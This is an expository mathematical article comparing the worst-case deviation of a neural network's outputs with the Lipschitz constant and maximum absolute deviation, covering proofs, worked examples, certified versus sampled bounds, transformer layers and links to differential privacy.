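# Worst-Case Deviation of a Neural Network's Output, Compared with the Lipschitz Constant

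## The three measures and the networks they are applied to

The worst-case deviation of a neural network is the largest distance between any two outputs that the network can produce on a stated set of inputs. The name comes from *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025), a University of Maryland paper that proves facts about one trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Stambler and colleagues posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 9 February 2025 and revised it on 25 May. The paper introduces worst-case deviation as "a variation on the Lipschitz constant and maximum absolute deviation", two much older measures that are easy to confuse with it.

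Mathematicians have long called this quantity the oscillation of a function on a set. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Oscillation of a function* defines it for functions that return a single number, as the difference between the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound of the values. It is infinite when the function is unbounded and zero exactly when the function is constant. ProofWiki's *Definition:Oscillation/Metric Space/Set* allows the outputs to be points in any space that has a distance, and defines the oscillation as the diameter of the set of outputs, which is the same as the 2025 definition.

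### Definitions

A function f assigns one output to each input. Its domain, X, is the set of inputs that a claim about f covers. The choice of domain matters a good deal. For an image classifier, X might be every possible image, or only the images that differ from one photograph by a little noise.

The inputs and outputs of a network are vectors, that is, lists of numbers, so measuring the distance between two of them takes a norm, a rule that gives a vector a length. The usual family is the p-norm, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define for a vector z with d entries as

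‖z‖ₚ = (|z₁|ᵖ + … + |z_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The 2-norm of a vector is its ordinary length, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For example, the vector (3, −4) has a 2-norm of 5 and an infinity-norm of 4. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference.

The last concept needed is the supremum of a set of values, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It is the same as the maximum unless the values approach it without reaching it. For example, the function 1 − 1/x, for x ≥ 1, has supremum 1 but no maximum.

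The three measures are then:

- Worst-case deviation: W(f; X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, over all pairs x, y in X.
- Lipschitz constant: Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of distinct x, y in X.
- Maximum absolute deviation about a centre c: sup ‖f(x) − c‖, over all x in X.

W is the supremum of the distance between the network's outputs over all pairs of inputs in the domain, however far apart the inputs are. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of that output distance divided by the distance between the inputs, so it gives the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a professor at Bonn, who first wrote down a condition of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). A local Lipschitz constant is the same supremum taken over a small region around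 a given input.

Maximum absolute deviation is measured from a chosen centre. For a function whose only outputs are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 14, it is 9 about the mean, 5, and 6 about 8, the midpoint between the smallest and largest outputs. The worst-case deviation of the same function is 12 and doesn't depend on a choice of centre.

W needs a norm only on the outputs, while Lip also needs one on the inputs, and Luo and colleagues allow the two norms to be different. Stambler and colleagues use the infinity-norm on outputs, so a worst-case deviation of 0.3 means that no single entry of the output changes by more than 0.3 between any two inputs in the domain.

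### Two functions that the measures rank in opposite order

For sin(100x) with x between 0 and 2π, Lip is 100 and W is 2. Luo and colleagues restate the standard result that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the largest size of its gradient if the domain contains the straight line between any two of its points. The derivative of sin(100x) is 100·cos(100x), which reaches 100, so Lip is 100. The outputs range from −1 to 1 and reach both, so W is 2. The first peak and the first trough are only about 0.03 apart, so a change of that size in x can move the output by 2, which is the most that any change in x can move it.

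The function x/100, for x between 0 and 1,000,000, has a slope of 0.01 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is also 0.01. But its outputs run from 0 to 10,000, so its worst-case deviation is 10,000.

| Function | Domain | Lipschitz constant | Worst-case deviation | Maximum absolute deviation about 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(100x) | 0 to 2π | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| x/100 | 0 to 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

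The sine's Lipschitz constant is ten thousand times that of the straight line, but its worst-case deviation is five thousand times smaller. The sensitivity rankings differ because the two measures bound different things. Moving the centre from 0 to 5,000 would halve the last entry for the line and leave its other two measures unchanged. Restricting the line's domain to the interval from 0 to 100 would reduce its worst-case deviation to 1 without changing its slope.

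The right measure depends on how the input can change. The Lipschitz constant suits disturbances of a known, small size. Brau and colleagues write about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to see or hear the difference but enough to change a classifier's answer. For these, it is natural to control how much the output changes per unit of input. That rate is a much less natural choice when a stranger can replace part of the input altogether, as when a user types whatever they like into a gap in a prompt. The input can then change as much as the domain permits, so even a low rate can allow a large total change in the output, as the straight line shows. W bounds that total change. Maximum absolute deviation suits cases where one output serves as a reference, such as the answer a system gave when someone last inspected it, and the concern is drift from that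 answer rather than the spread among all the others.

### Certificates and estimates

A certificate is a proved upper bound. For example, sin(100x) always lies between −1 and 1, so W is at most 2. An estimate comes from computing the outputs for a sample of inputs, and it gives only a lower bound on W or Lip. If the outputs for one pair of inputs differ by 1.7, then W is at least 1.7. Testing a million more pairs without finding a larger difference doesn't prove that W is at most 1.7, because an untested pair could still have one.

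Sampling can miss all of a function's variation. For example, sin(100x) is zero at all 201 points of the even grid 0, π/100, 2π/100, ..., 2π. The estimates of the worst-case deviation and the Lipschitz constant from these points are therefore both 0, while the true values are 2 and 100.

Random inputs avoid that particular problem, but not the general one. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, measured how severe it gets. They trained 100 recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, to predict the water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. They then computed lower bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants from ten million random pairs of inputs and, separately, from a search that repeatedly adjusted the inputs to increase the ratio. They obtained certified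 upper bounds by solving an optimization problem.

On sequences of one step, the certificate was on average less than 1% above the best value that the search found, which leaves little doubt about the true constant. On long sequences the gap settled at roughly 30%. Random sampling always gave lower values than the search and fell further behind as the sequences grew, because the worst inputs make up a smaller share of a larger space. Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn that the sampled figure can make a network look less sensitive than it is. A certificate is safe but may be loose, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to tell how much of it is slack in the proof and how much is a worst case that the search missed. Hamelbeck and Schiffer suspect that it is mostly slack in the proof.

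Gradient-based estimates have the same limitation. Software can compute a network's gradient at any chosen point, and searching for points with larger gradients often gives a useful estimate of the Lipschitz constant. But the estimate reflects only the points visited, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) lists such methods as practical but without a strict upper bound. CLEVER, another method in Luo and colleagues' review, samples gradients near an input and fits a statistical distribution to the largest ones to extrapolate to the supremum. The result can be above or below the true value, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

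A language model has finitely many possible inputs when the text length is fixed, so in principle one could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and ten open positions, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts to try.

Whether an estimate is too high or too low matters because people build further guarantees on these numbers. Brau and colleagues use the word "certificate" more narrowly, for a radius around one input within which a classifier's answer cannot change. In the 2-norm, the radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. If the true constant is 10 and someone uses a sampled value of 5, the formula gives a radius twice as large as the true constant would give, and the classifier's answer may change inside a region declared safe. An overestimate would only make the radius smaller than necessary.

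### The parts of a transformer

A network is a chain of simpler functions called layers, and nearly every certificate for a whole network starts from bounds on its layers. The model that Stambler and colleagues analyse has one of each of the following parts, which together cover all the important kinds of layer.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, all 0 except a single 1. In the infinity-norm, any two different tokens are 1 apart, so "cat" is no nearer to "kitten" than to "tax". There are no valid inputs between one token and another.

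A linear layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix A of learned weights and usually adds a learned vector b, giving Ax + b. Each entry of Ax is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The model's first step, the embedding, is a linear layer that turns each one-hot vector into a shorter vector (512 numbers in the 2025 experiments). The last step is also a linear layer.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). The model's feed-forward block applies a linear layer, a ReLU and a second linear layer to each token's vector separately. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, the two linear layers would be equivalent to one.

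Layer normalization subtracts a mean, divides by √(variance + ε), and then applies a learned scale and shift. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Most transformers compute the mean and variance over the entries of one token's vector. Stambler and colleagues compute them separately for each coordinate, over all positions in the text, so changing one token alters the normalized vectors of all the others.

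Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. The list (2, 1, 0) becomes roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and adding the same amount to all three numbers would not change these weights.

An attention head is the part that moves information between tokens. It applies three linear maps to each token's vector to make a query, a key and a value. An attention score is the dot product of one token's query and another's key, divided by a fixed scaling factor. Softmax converts a token's scores into weights, and the head's output for that token is the weighted average of all the values. Attention is the hardest of these parts to bound because the input affects both the weights and the values they multiply. A transformer normally runs several heads side by side and joins their outputs.

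The final linear layer produces the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax can turn them into probabilities, or the model can pick the token with the largest logit, which is the setting that Stambler and colleagues study. (Their paper also uses "logit" for attention scores, which are a different quantity.) The worst-case deviation of a language model usually means the worst-case deviation of its logits. If this is small enough compared with the gap between the two largest logits, the next token cannot change, whatever the rest of the text contains.

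## What follows from the definitions alone

For any function f with domain X, the worst-case deviation W(f; X) is the diameter of the set of outputs f(X), that is, the supremum of the distances between pairs of points in f(X).

W therefore depends only on which outputs occur. Reassigning the same outputs to different inputs leaves W unchanged but can greatly change the Lipschitz constant. *A note on Serrin's overdetermined problem* (2014) illustrates this contrast for functions on a closed curve. It uses one oscillation but two Lipschitz constants, because the distance between two points can be measured either along the curve or in a straight line.

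W is also a seminorm, which is a measure of size that behaves like a norm except that some nonzero objects can have size zero. For bounded functions f and g on the same domain and any number a:

- W(f) is zero exactly when f is constant.
- W(a·f) = |a|·W(f).
- W(f + g) ≤ W(f) + W(g), the triangle inequality.

If f is constant, every distance between outputs is zero, so W(f) = 0. Otherwise, some pair of outputs lies a positive distance apart, and W(f) is at least that distance. Multiplying f by a multiplies every distance by |a|, so W(af) = |a|W(f). W also satisfies the triangle inequality. For any inputs x and y, the change in f + g is the change in f plus the change in g, so its length is at most ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖, which is at most W(f) + W(g). This bound holds for every pair, so it holds for the supremum, which gives W(f + g) ≤ W(f) + W(g).

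Adding a fixed vector to every output of a network leaves W unchanged. Both W and the Lipschitz constant are seminorms that are zero exactly for constant functions, so they differ only in how they measure the sensitivity of non-constant functions.

### One output entry at a time

In the infinity-norm, W has a much simpler form. Write f₁, …, fₙ for the n entries of the output. Then

W(f; X) = maxᵢ (sup fᵢ − inf fᵢ),

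where the infimum, inf, is the largest number that no value falls below. To prove it, note that the infinity-norm distance between f(x) and f(y) is the largest of the differences |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)|. Taking the largest over entries and the supremum over pairs can happen in either order, so W is the largest, over entries, of the supremum of |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)|. For one entry, no such difference exceeds sup fᵢ − inf fᵢ. Choosing x with fᵢ(x) near the top of the range and y with fᵢ(y) near the bottom brings the difference as close to that number as one likes.

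This replaces a search over pairs of inputs with 2n searches over single inputs, one for the maximum and one for the minimum of each output entry. It also means that if a method bounds each output entry above and below, the width of the widest interval is a guaranteed upper bound on W.

In general, the ranges of the individual entries don't determine the worst-case deviation in the 2-norm, because different entries may reach their extremes on different pairs of inputs. Suppose a function takes only three values, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, √3/2), which are the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. Its worst-case deviation in the 2-norm is 1. The two entries have ranges of 1 and about 0.866, which give only an upper bound of √(1² + 0.866²) ≈ 1.32.

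### Distance from a centre

If D(f; c) is the maximum absolute deviation of f about a centre c, then W(f) ≤ 2·D(f; c) for every c. This follows from the triangle inequality, since f(x) and f(y) are each within D(f; c) of c.

W gives no general upper bound on D, since moving c far from the outputs makes D arbitrarily large. But if c is itself an output, say f(x₀), then each distance ‖f(x) − c‖ is one of the distances in the definition of W, so D(f; c) ≤ W(f) ≤ 2D(f; c). Running a model once and proving that no other input changes the output by more than 0.1 therefore shows that W is at most 0.2. W can equal either bound. With c = 0, the outputs 0 and 1 give D = W = 1, while the outputs −1, 0 and 1 give D = 1 and W = 2.

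The bound D ≤ W also holds when c is a weighted average of outputs, such as their mean. The distance from f(x) to an average is at most the average of the distances from f(x) to the outputs in it, and each of those distances is at most W. By the same argument, any two averages are also at most W apart. *Towards the methodology for solving the minimum enclosing ball and related problems* (2024) states this result as a set having the same diameter as its convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points, and credits it to Hocking and Young. Averaging outputs never increases the worst-case deviation, which is useful for attention heads because they take weighted averages.

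The smallest D over all choices of centre c is called the circumradius or Chebyshev radius, R. It is at least W/2, because W ≤ 2D for every centre, and at most W, because any output can serve as the centre. In the infinity-norm, R is exactly W/2. No output entry has a range wider than W, so setting each entry of c to the midpoint of that entry's range puts every output within W/2 of c.

The midpoint need not be a sensible output, however. Suppose a classifier is certain of a different class on each of three inputs, so its outputs are the probability vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the infinity-norm W is 1, and the best centre is (½, ½, ½), at distance ½ from all three. But its entries add up to 1.5, so it isn't a probability vector. Any probability vector has some entry of at most 1/3, so it is at least 2/3 away from one of the outputs. Adams, Bogatyi and colleagues (2026),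 in *Gromov–Hausdorff distance and Jung constant of finite-dimensional normed spaces*, use these three points to show that restricting the centre to the convex hull can change the answer. With n classes the same argument gives a distance of 1 − 1/n, so for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens the best permissible centre is hardly better than one of the outputs.

In the 2-norm even an unrestricted centre can't always achieve W/2. For the equilateral triangle, a centre at distance ½ from all three corners would have to be the midpoint of every side at once. The best centre is the middle of the triangle, which is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 from each corner. Heinrich Jung proved the general result in 1901. For outputs with n entries,

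R ≤ W·√(n/(2(n+1))).

The factor is 0.5 for n = 1, 0.577 for n = 2 and 0.612 for n = 3, and it approaches 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 as n grows. The corners of a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle for n = 2, a regular tetrahedron for n = 3) reach the bound. According to *Geometrical bounds for the variance and recentered moments* (2020), every closed and bounded set that reaches the bound contains the corners of such a simplex, with sides equal to the set's diameter.

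There is a short proof for a finite set of outputs, and a limiting argument extends it to the rest. At the best centre c, some outputs lie at distance exactly R, and c must be a weighted average of these. Otherwise one could move c slightly towards all of them at once and get a smaller radius. At most n + 1 of them are needed, say y₁, …, yₖ, with positive weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. Let yⱼ be the one with the largest weight, so that αⱼ ≥ 1/(n+1). Since the weighted average of the vectors yᵢ − c is zero, expanding the squares gives

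Σᵢ αᵢ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² = R² + R² = 2R².

The term with i = j is zero and every other squared distance is at most W², so 2R² ≤ (1 − αⱼ)W² ≤ W²·n/(n+1). Dividing by 2 and taking square roots gives Jung's bound.

For an arbitrary norm, Adams and colleagues quote the weaker bound R ≤ W·n/(n+1). The best possible factor for a particular norm can be hard to find. A 2019 survey listed the factor for the 1-norm on vectors with five entries as unknown, and Li (2026) proved in *Upper bounds for Jung constants of ℓ₁ᵈ* that it is 3/4.

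Jung's theorem also turns a worst-case bound into a bound on the variance of the outputs when the inputs are random, with any distribution on X. The variance here is the mean squared 2-norm distance of the outputs from their mean. No other point has a smaller mean squared distance to the outputs, so the variance is at most the mean squared distance from c, which is at most R². A certificate for W therefore bounds the variance by W²·n/(2(n+1)), which is always less than W²/2. *Geometrical bounds for the variance and recentered moments* proves the variance bound separately and derives Jung's theorem from it.

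### The Lipschitz constant and the size of the domain

The basic inequality between the two main measures is

W(f; X) ≤ Lip(f)·diameter(X).

For any inputs x and y in X, the distance between their outputs is at most Lip(f)·‖x − y‖, and ‖x − y‖ is at most the diameter of X.

When both factors are finite, equality holds exactly when a pair of inputs can be chosen arbitrarily close to the maximum distance apart, with the output changing between them at a rate arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz constant. The function x/100 on the interval from 0 to 1,000,000 satisfies this condition, since 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 = W. For sin(100x) between 0 and 2π, the inequality gives about 628, although W is 2, because the sine changes at its full rate only over very short distances.

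No constant C satisfies Lip(f) ≤ C·W(f) for every function f on an interval. For example, the functions sin(nx) with n = 1, 2, 3, ... all have a worst-case deviation of 2 between 0 and 2π, but their Lipschitz constants are n, which grows without limit. A step function has an infinite Lipschitz constant. Let f(x) be 0 for 0 ≤ x < ½ and 1 for ½ ≤ x ≤ 1. Then W(f) is 1, but for two inputs a distance h apart on either side of the step, the ratio of output change to input change is 1/h, which has no upper limit as h shrinks. Choosing the token with the largest logit is a step function of this kind, since an arbitrarily small change in the logits can change the choice.

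Extra information about the gradient can make up for the missing bound. *Bang's problem and symplectic invariants* (2014) proves that if a scalar function has a continuous gradient on a ball of radius 1, its maximum minus its minimum is at least twice the smallest size of its gradient. On a ball of radius r, the bound becomes 2r times that size. It is exact for x/100 on an interval of radius 500,000, where the slope is 0.01 throughout. But it is useless for sin(100x), whose slope is zero at some points, and it doesn't involve the largest slope, which determines Lip.

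A gap between the inputs is more useful. If any two distinct inputs are at least δ apart, the ratio in the definition of the Lipschitz constant is never more than W/δ. Together with the basic inequality, this gives

W/diameter(X) ≤ Lip ≤ W/δ.

### Why the two measures coincide on tokens

Text is a domain with such a gap. We can represent a text of n tokens as a matrix whose rows are the one-hot vectors of its tokens, and measure the distance between two texts by the largest absolute entry of the difference between their matrices. At each position, the two rows are 1 apart in the infinity norm if the tokens differ and 0 apart if they match. Any two different texts of n tokens are therefore exactly 1 apart, whether they differ in one token or in all of them.

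Both δ and the diameter are then 1, so Lip and W are equal on the token domain itself for every function of the text. Stambler and colleagues, who introduced W, use this norm for matrices.

The difference appears when someone bounds the Lipschitz constant over a continuous space that contains the one-hot vectors, as the usual methods do. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a text of one token, and the function sin(200πt), where t is the first entry of the vector. The output is 0 for both tokens, so W and Lip are both 0. Over all vectors (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant rises to 200π ≈ 628, while W rises only to 2. The bound of 628 is valid for the tokens, but it almost entirely reflects the function's behaviour at inputs that no text can produce.

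The equality also holds only for the network as a function of its tokens. After the embedding layer, the vectors for different tokens are not all the same distance apart, so Lip and W can differ for the remaining layers. The equality can also fail under a different input norm. Each position where two texts differ puts a 1 and a −1 into the difference between their matrices. If the norm is the sum of the absolute entries instead of the largest one, the matrices of two texts that differ at k positions are therefore 2k apart, and Lip can be anywhere between W/(2n) and W/2.

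### The modulus of continuity

A single function contains both measures. The modulus of continuity, ω(δ), is the largest change in the output between two inputs that are at most δ apart:

ω(δ) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, over all x, y in X with ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ.

On a domain of finite diameter, W is ω at δ = diameter(X), because every pair of inputs is within that distance. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of ω(δ)/δ over all positive δ. This supremum is at most Lip because ω(δ) ≤ Lip·δ. It is also at least Lip, because two inputs at distance d > 0 have outputs at most ω(d) apart, so their ratio of output distance to input distance is at most ω(d)/d. On a graph of ω, W is the final height of the curve, and Lip is the slope of the shallowest straight line from the origin that stays on or above the curve.

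| Function | Domain | ω(δ) | W | Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(100x) | 0 to 2π | 2·sin(50δ) up to δ = π/100, then 2 | 2 | 100 |
| x/100 | 0 to 1,000,000 | δ/100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| √x | 0 to 1 | √δ | 1 | infinite |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 for every δ > 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Any f on one-hot texts | all texts of n tokens | 0 below δ = 1, then W | W | W |

The square root is continuous, so an infinite Lipschitz constant doesn't require a jump. Its graph is simply vertical at zero.

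Someone with certificates for both measures can use whichever gives the smaller bound, since ω(δ) ≤ min(Lip·δ, W). The two bounds are equal at δ = W/Lip. For sin(100x) this is 0.02, so the Lipschitz bound is tighter for changes in x smaller than 0.02 and W is tighter for larger ones. For x/100 it is 1,000,000, the full length of the domain, so W never improves on the Lipschitz bound.

### Rules for building a certificate

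Certifying a whole network requires rules for combining bounds on its parts. Stambler and colleagues prove four in an appendix. One of them, the triangle inequality, lets them add the bounds on components that run in parallel. The resulting bound can be loose when the components cancel. For example, f and −f sum to zero, which has no deviation, but the rule gives a bound of 2·W(f).

Lifting, which enlarges the domain by letting two linked parts of the input vary independently, never decreases W. If X is contained in the set Y × Z of all combinations of a part from Y and a part from Z, then W(f; X) ≤ W(f; Y × Z), because the supremum over Y × Z includes every pair of inputs in X. Stambler and colleagues use this rule to separate the tokens from the scale and shift that layer normalization computes from them. The resulting bound is easier to calculate but may be much larger than W(f; X). For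 example, let f(y, z) = y − z on the domain where y = z and both lie between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, so W is 0. If y and z can vary separately, the output can be anything from −1 to 1, so W is 2.

The composition rule covers layers that follow one another. Write g∘f for the function that applies f and then g. Then

W(g∘f; X) ≤ Lip(g)·W(f; X).

Stambler and colleagues state this for any g but write out the proof only for linear maps, though the general case is no harder. For any x and y in X, the distance between g(f(x)) and g(f(y)) is at most Lip(g)·‖f(x) − f(y)‖ by the definition of Lip, and this is at most Lip(g)·W(f; X). Lip(g) only has to be valid on a set that contains all of f's outputs.

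If g can't vary much, its range gives another bound. For any set Y that contains f(X), W(g∘f; X) ≤ W(g; Y), because every output of g∘f on X is an output of g on Y. Let g(t) be 50t clipped to [0, 1], so that Lip(g) is 50 and W(g) is 1. If W(f) is 10, the Lipschitz rule gives a bound of 500, while the range of g gives 1. If W(f) is 0.001, the Lipschitz rule gives 0.05, which is twenty times smaller than the bound from the range.

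Unlike Lipschitz constants, worst-case deviations cannot be multiplied along a chain of functions to bound the deviation of the composition. For example, let f(x) = x/100 for x between −π/2 and π/2, and let g(t) = sin(100t). Then W(f) is about 0.031 and W(g) is 2, so their product is about 0.063. But g∘f is sin(x), which has a worst-case deviation of 2 on this domain because g stretches the small range of f across the whole interval from −1 to 1.

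A certificate for a chain of layers can therefore start from any layer whose outputs are known to be within some distance of each other. Suppose that three layers have Lipschitz constants of 3, 20 and 2, and that the inputs are at most 10 apart. Multiplying these four numbers gives a bound of 1,200 on the distance between final outputs. If the second layer's outputs can be shown to be at most 1 apart, only the third layer's constant is needed, and the bound is 2 × 1 = 2.

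The remaining rule is that if q > p, then W in the q-norm is at most W in the p-norm, because the q-norm of a vector z is never larger than its p-norm. To prove this, rescale z so that its p-norm is 1. Every entry then has absolute value at most 1, so raising it to the higher power q can't make it larger than raising it to the power p, and the sum of the q-th powers is at most 1. For the infinity-norm, the bound holds because the largest absolute entry is at most 1. A 2-norm certificate is therefore also an infinity-norm certificate. Converting an infinity-norm certificate to a 2-norm certificate requires multiplying the bound by √n, since a vector of n entries, all equal to 1, has a 2-norm of √n and an infinity-norm of 1. For 30,000 logits, this factor is about 173.

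Lipschitz constants don't follow this rule when the same norm measures both inputs and outputs, because changing the norm also changes the denominator. The function that maps a number x to the vector (x, x) has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the 1-norm and 1 in the infinity-norm. The function that adds two numbers has a constant of 1 in the 1-norm and 2 in the infinity-norm.

### Changing one coordinate at a time

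Statisticians and privacy researchers use a version of W in which only one part of the input changes. Suppose that an input has n coordinates, such as the tokens of a text or the records in a database, and that every combination of values belongs to the domain. Let cᵢ be the supremum of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ over pairs that differ only in coordinate i. Then

maxᵢ cᵢ ≤ W ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The lower bound holds because pairs that differ in one coordinate are among the pairs that W covers. For the upper bound, go from x to y by replacing one coordinate at a time. Let z₀ = x, and let zᵢ have the first i coordinates of y and the rest of x, so that zₙ = y. The total change is a telescoping sum,

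f(x) − f(y) = [f(z₀) − f(z₁)] + [f(z₁) − f(z₂)] + … + [f(zₙ₋₁) − f(zₙ)],

and the i-th bracket has length at most cᵢ. For n bits, each 0 or 1, their sum reaches the upper bound, with every cᵢ equal to 1 and W equal to n. Their parity, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even, reaches the lower bound. Every cᵢ is again 1, but so is W.

The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ. With this distance, the Lipschitz constant Lip is the largest cᵢ, and *Quantum Hamming Metrics* (2025) gives the comparison W ≤ n·Lip ≤ n·W. The distance can also be weighted so that a difference in coordinate i counts as cᵢ instead of 1. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) states that the limits cᵢ hold exactly when the Lipschitz constant for this weighted distance is at most 1. The diameter of the domain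 is then c₁ + … + cₙ, so the telescoping bound is a case of W ≤ Lip·diameter(X).

The replacement steps must stay inside the domain. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) calls this condition the path property and uses it to extend bounds for neighbouring datasets to datasets any distance apart. The condition fails, for instance, if the domain consists of all orderings of m different words, since replacing a single word never gives another ordering. Every cᵢ is then zero, but W can be large. Swapping two words does give another ordering, and at most m − 1 swaps turn any ordering into any other. If no swap changes the output by more than s, then W ≤ (m − 1)·s.

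For functions that return a single number, the cᵢ appear in McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded differences inequality. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) calls them McDiarmid subdiameters and notes that each is itself a seminorm, equal to zero if f doesn't depend on that coordinate. As Zhao, in *Concentration of measure*, states the inequality, if the coordinates are independent random variables, the probability that f exceeds its mean by λ or more is at most

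exp(−2λ²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

and the same bound holds for falling below the mean.

One of Zhao's examples shows how different this inequality is from a worst-case guarantee. It counts the kinds that never appear when n items are drawn at random, with replacement, from n kinds. Changing one draw changes the count by at most 1. With n = 10,000, the count can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so W is 9,999. But the mean is about 3,679, and the probability of being 201 or more away from it is below 0.0007. The inequality doesn't cover inputs chosen on purpose. Someone who can pick all the draws can make the count 9,999 by drawing the same kind every time, and someone who writes a prompt can choose its tokens just as freely.

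In differential privacy, the largest one-record change is called the global sensitivity. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues defined it in the 1-norm in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), as the smallest number S(f) that bounds ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₁ for all databases x and y that differ in a single entry. They describe it as a Lipschitz condition in the Hamming distance. To publish f(x) without revealing much about any one person, they add random noise with scale S(f)/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a histogram, changing one record takes 1 from one bin and adds 1 to another, so S(f) is 2 however many bins there are. The worst-case deviation W for n records is 2n, reached when all the records move from one bin to another. Noise on the scale of W would hide the whole database as well as each individual, so the published counts would be useless.

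The maximum absolute deviation also has a one-coordinate counterpart, local sensitivity, which *Individual Sensitivity Preprocessing for Data Privacy* (2018) mentions alongside global sensitivity. Local sensitivity is the largest change in output that altering a single record of a fixed database can cause. The output on that database is the centre from which the change is measured.

### The maximum deviation between two models

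*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) defines a different quantity with a similar name, the maximum deviation. This is the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all inputs x in a chosen set, where D here is any measure of the difference between two outputs. The model f is the one under assessment, and f₀ is a reference model that people already regard as safe, such as an established credit score or an approved version of a medical device. The maximum deviation compares two models on the same input, whereas W compares one model's outputs on two inputs.

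If f₀ is a constant, which they call the simplest case, and D is the distance in a norm, their quantity is the maximum absolute deviation about that constant. Otherwise, neither number determines the other. Adding 100 to every output of a scalar model leaves its W unchanged, but the new model is 100 away from the original. Two identical models have a maximum deviation of 0 from each other, whatever their W.

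The triangle inequality does connect them. If f and f₀ are never more than M apart on the same input, then f − f₀ is never more than M from zero, so its worst-case deviation is at most 2M, and

W(f) ≤ W(f₀) + 2M.

A certificate for a simple reference model can therefore be used to bound the deviation of a complicated model that stays close to it. If W(f₀) is 0.3 and M is 0.05, then W(f) is at most 0.4. The bound on M has to cover the whole domain, including rare inputs. Wei and colleagues say their own tests should also cover such inputs, for example a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C.

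## Which measure is easier to bound for each kind of layer

Most kinds of layer have a convenient formula for only one of the two measures. Lip is usually easier to bound for layers whose outputs can grow without limit, and W is easier for layers whose outputs stay within a fixed region for every input.

### Linear and convolutional layers

A linear layer Ax + b adds the same vector b to every output, so b affects neither measure. The difference between two outputs is A(x − y), and Lip is therefore the operator norm of A, the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector:

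‖A‖ = sup ‖Az‖ / ‖z‖, over all nonzero z.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives the formulas for the operator norm of a matrix A in the two most common norms. In the infinity-norm, it is the largest row sum of absolute values, maxᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|. In the 2-norm, it is the largest singular value of A. Computing the row sums takes one pass over the matrix. Software usually finds the singular value by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by A and its transpose repeatedly until the vector's direction settles. Each step measures how much A stretches one vector, so the result approaches the true constant from below and is an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves an inequality with a special case that gives an upper bound that is quick to compute: ‖A‖₂ ≤ √(‖A‖₁·‖A‖∞), where ‖A‖₁ is the largest column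 sum of absolute values.

If the inputs can be any vectors at all, W is infinite for every matrix except zero, because doubling z doubles Az. On a box, where each input entry xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, there is an exact formula in the infinity-norm. The i-th output is largest when xⱼ = uⱼ wherever Aᵢⱼ is positive and xⱼ = lⱼ wherever it is negative, and it is smallest for the opposite choices. The j-th term changes by |Aᵢⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ) between the two, so

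W = maxᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ).

For a linear layer, W equals Lip times the diameter of the box when all the box's sides have the same length, and can be much smaller otherwise. For example, if the output is x₁ + 100x₂, and x₁ has a range of 10 and x₂ a range of 0.01, then W is 10 + 1 = 11. Lip is 101 and the diameter is 10, so their product is 1,010.

In the 2-norm, Lip is easier to bound than W when the inputs range over a box. The worst pair of inputs is at two opposite corners of the box, but for an input with 512 entries the box has 2⁵¹² corners, and there is no simple formula for finding the right pair. On a ball of radius r, W is 2r times the largest singular value.

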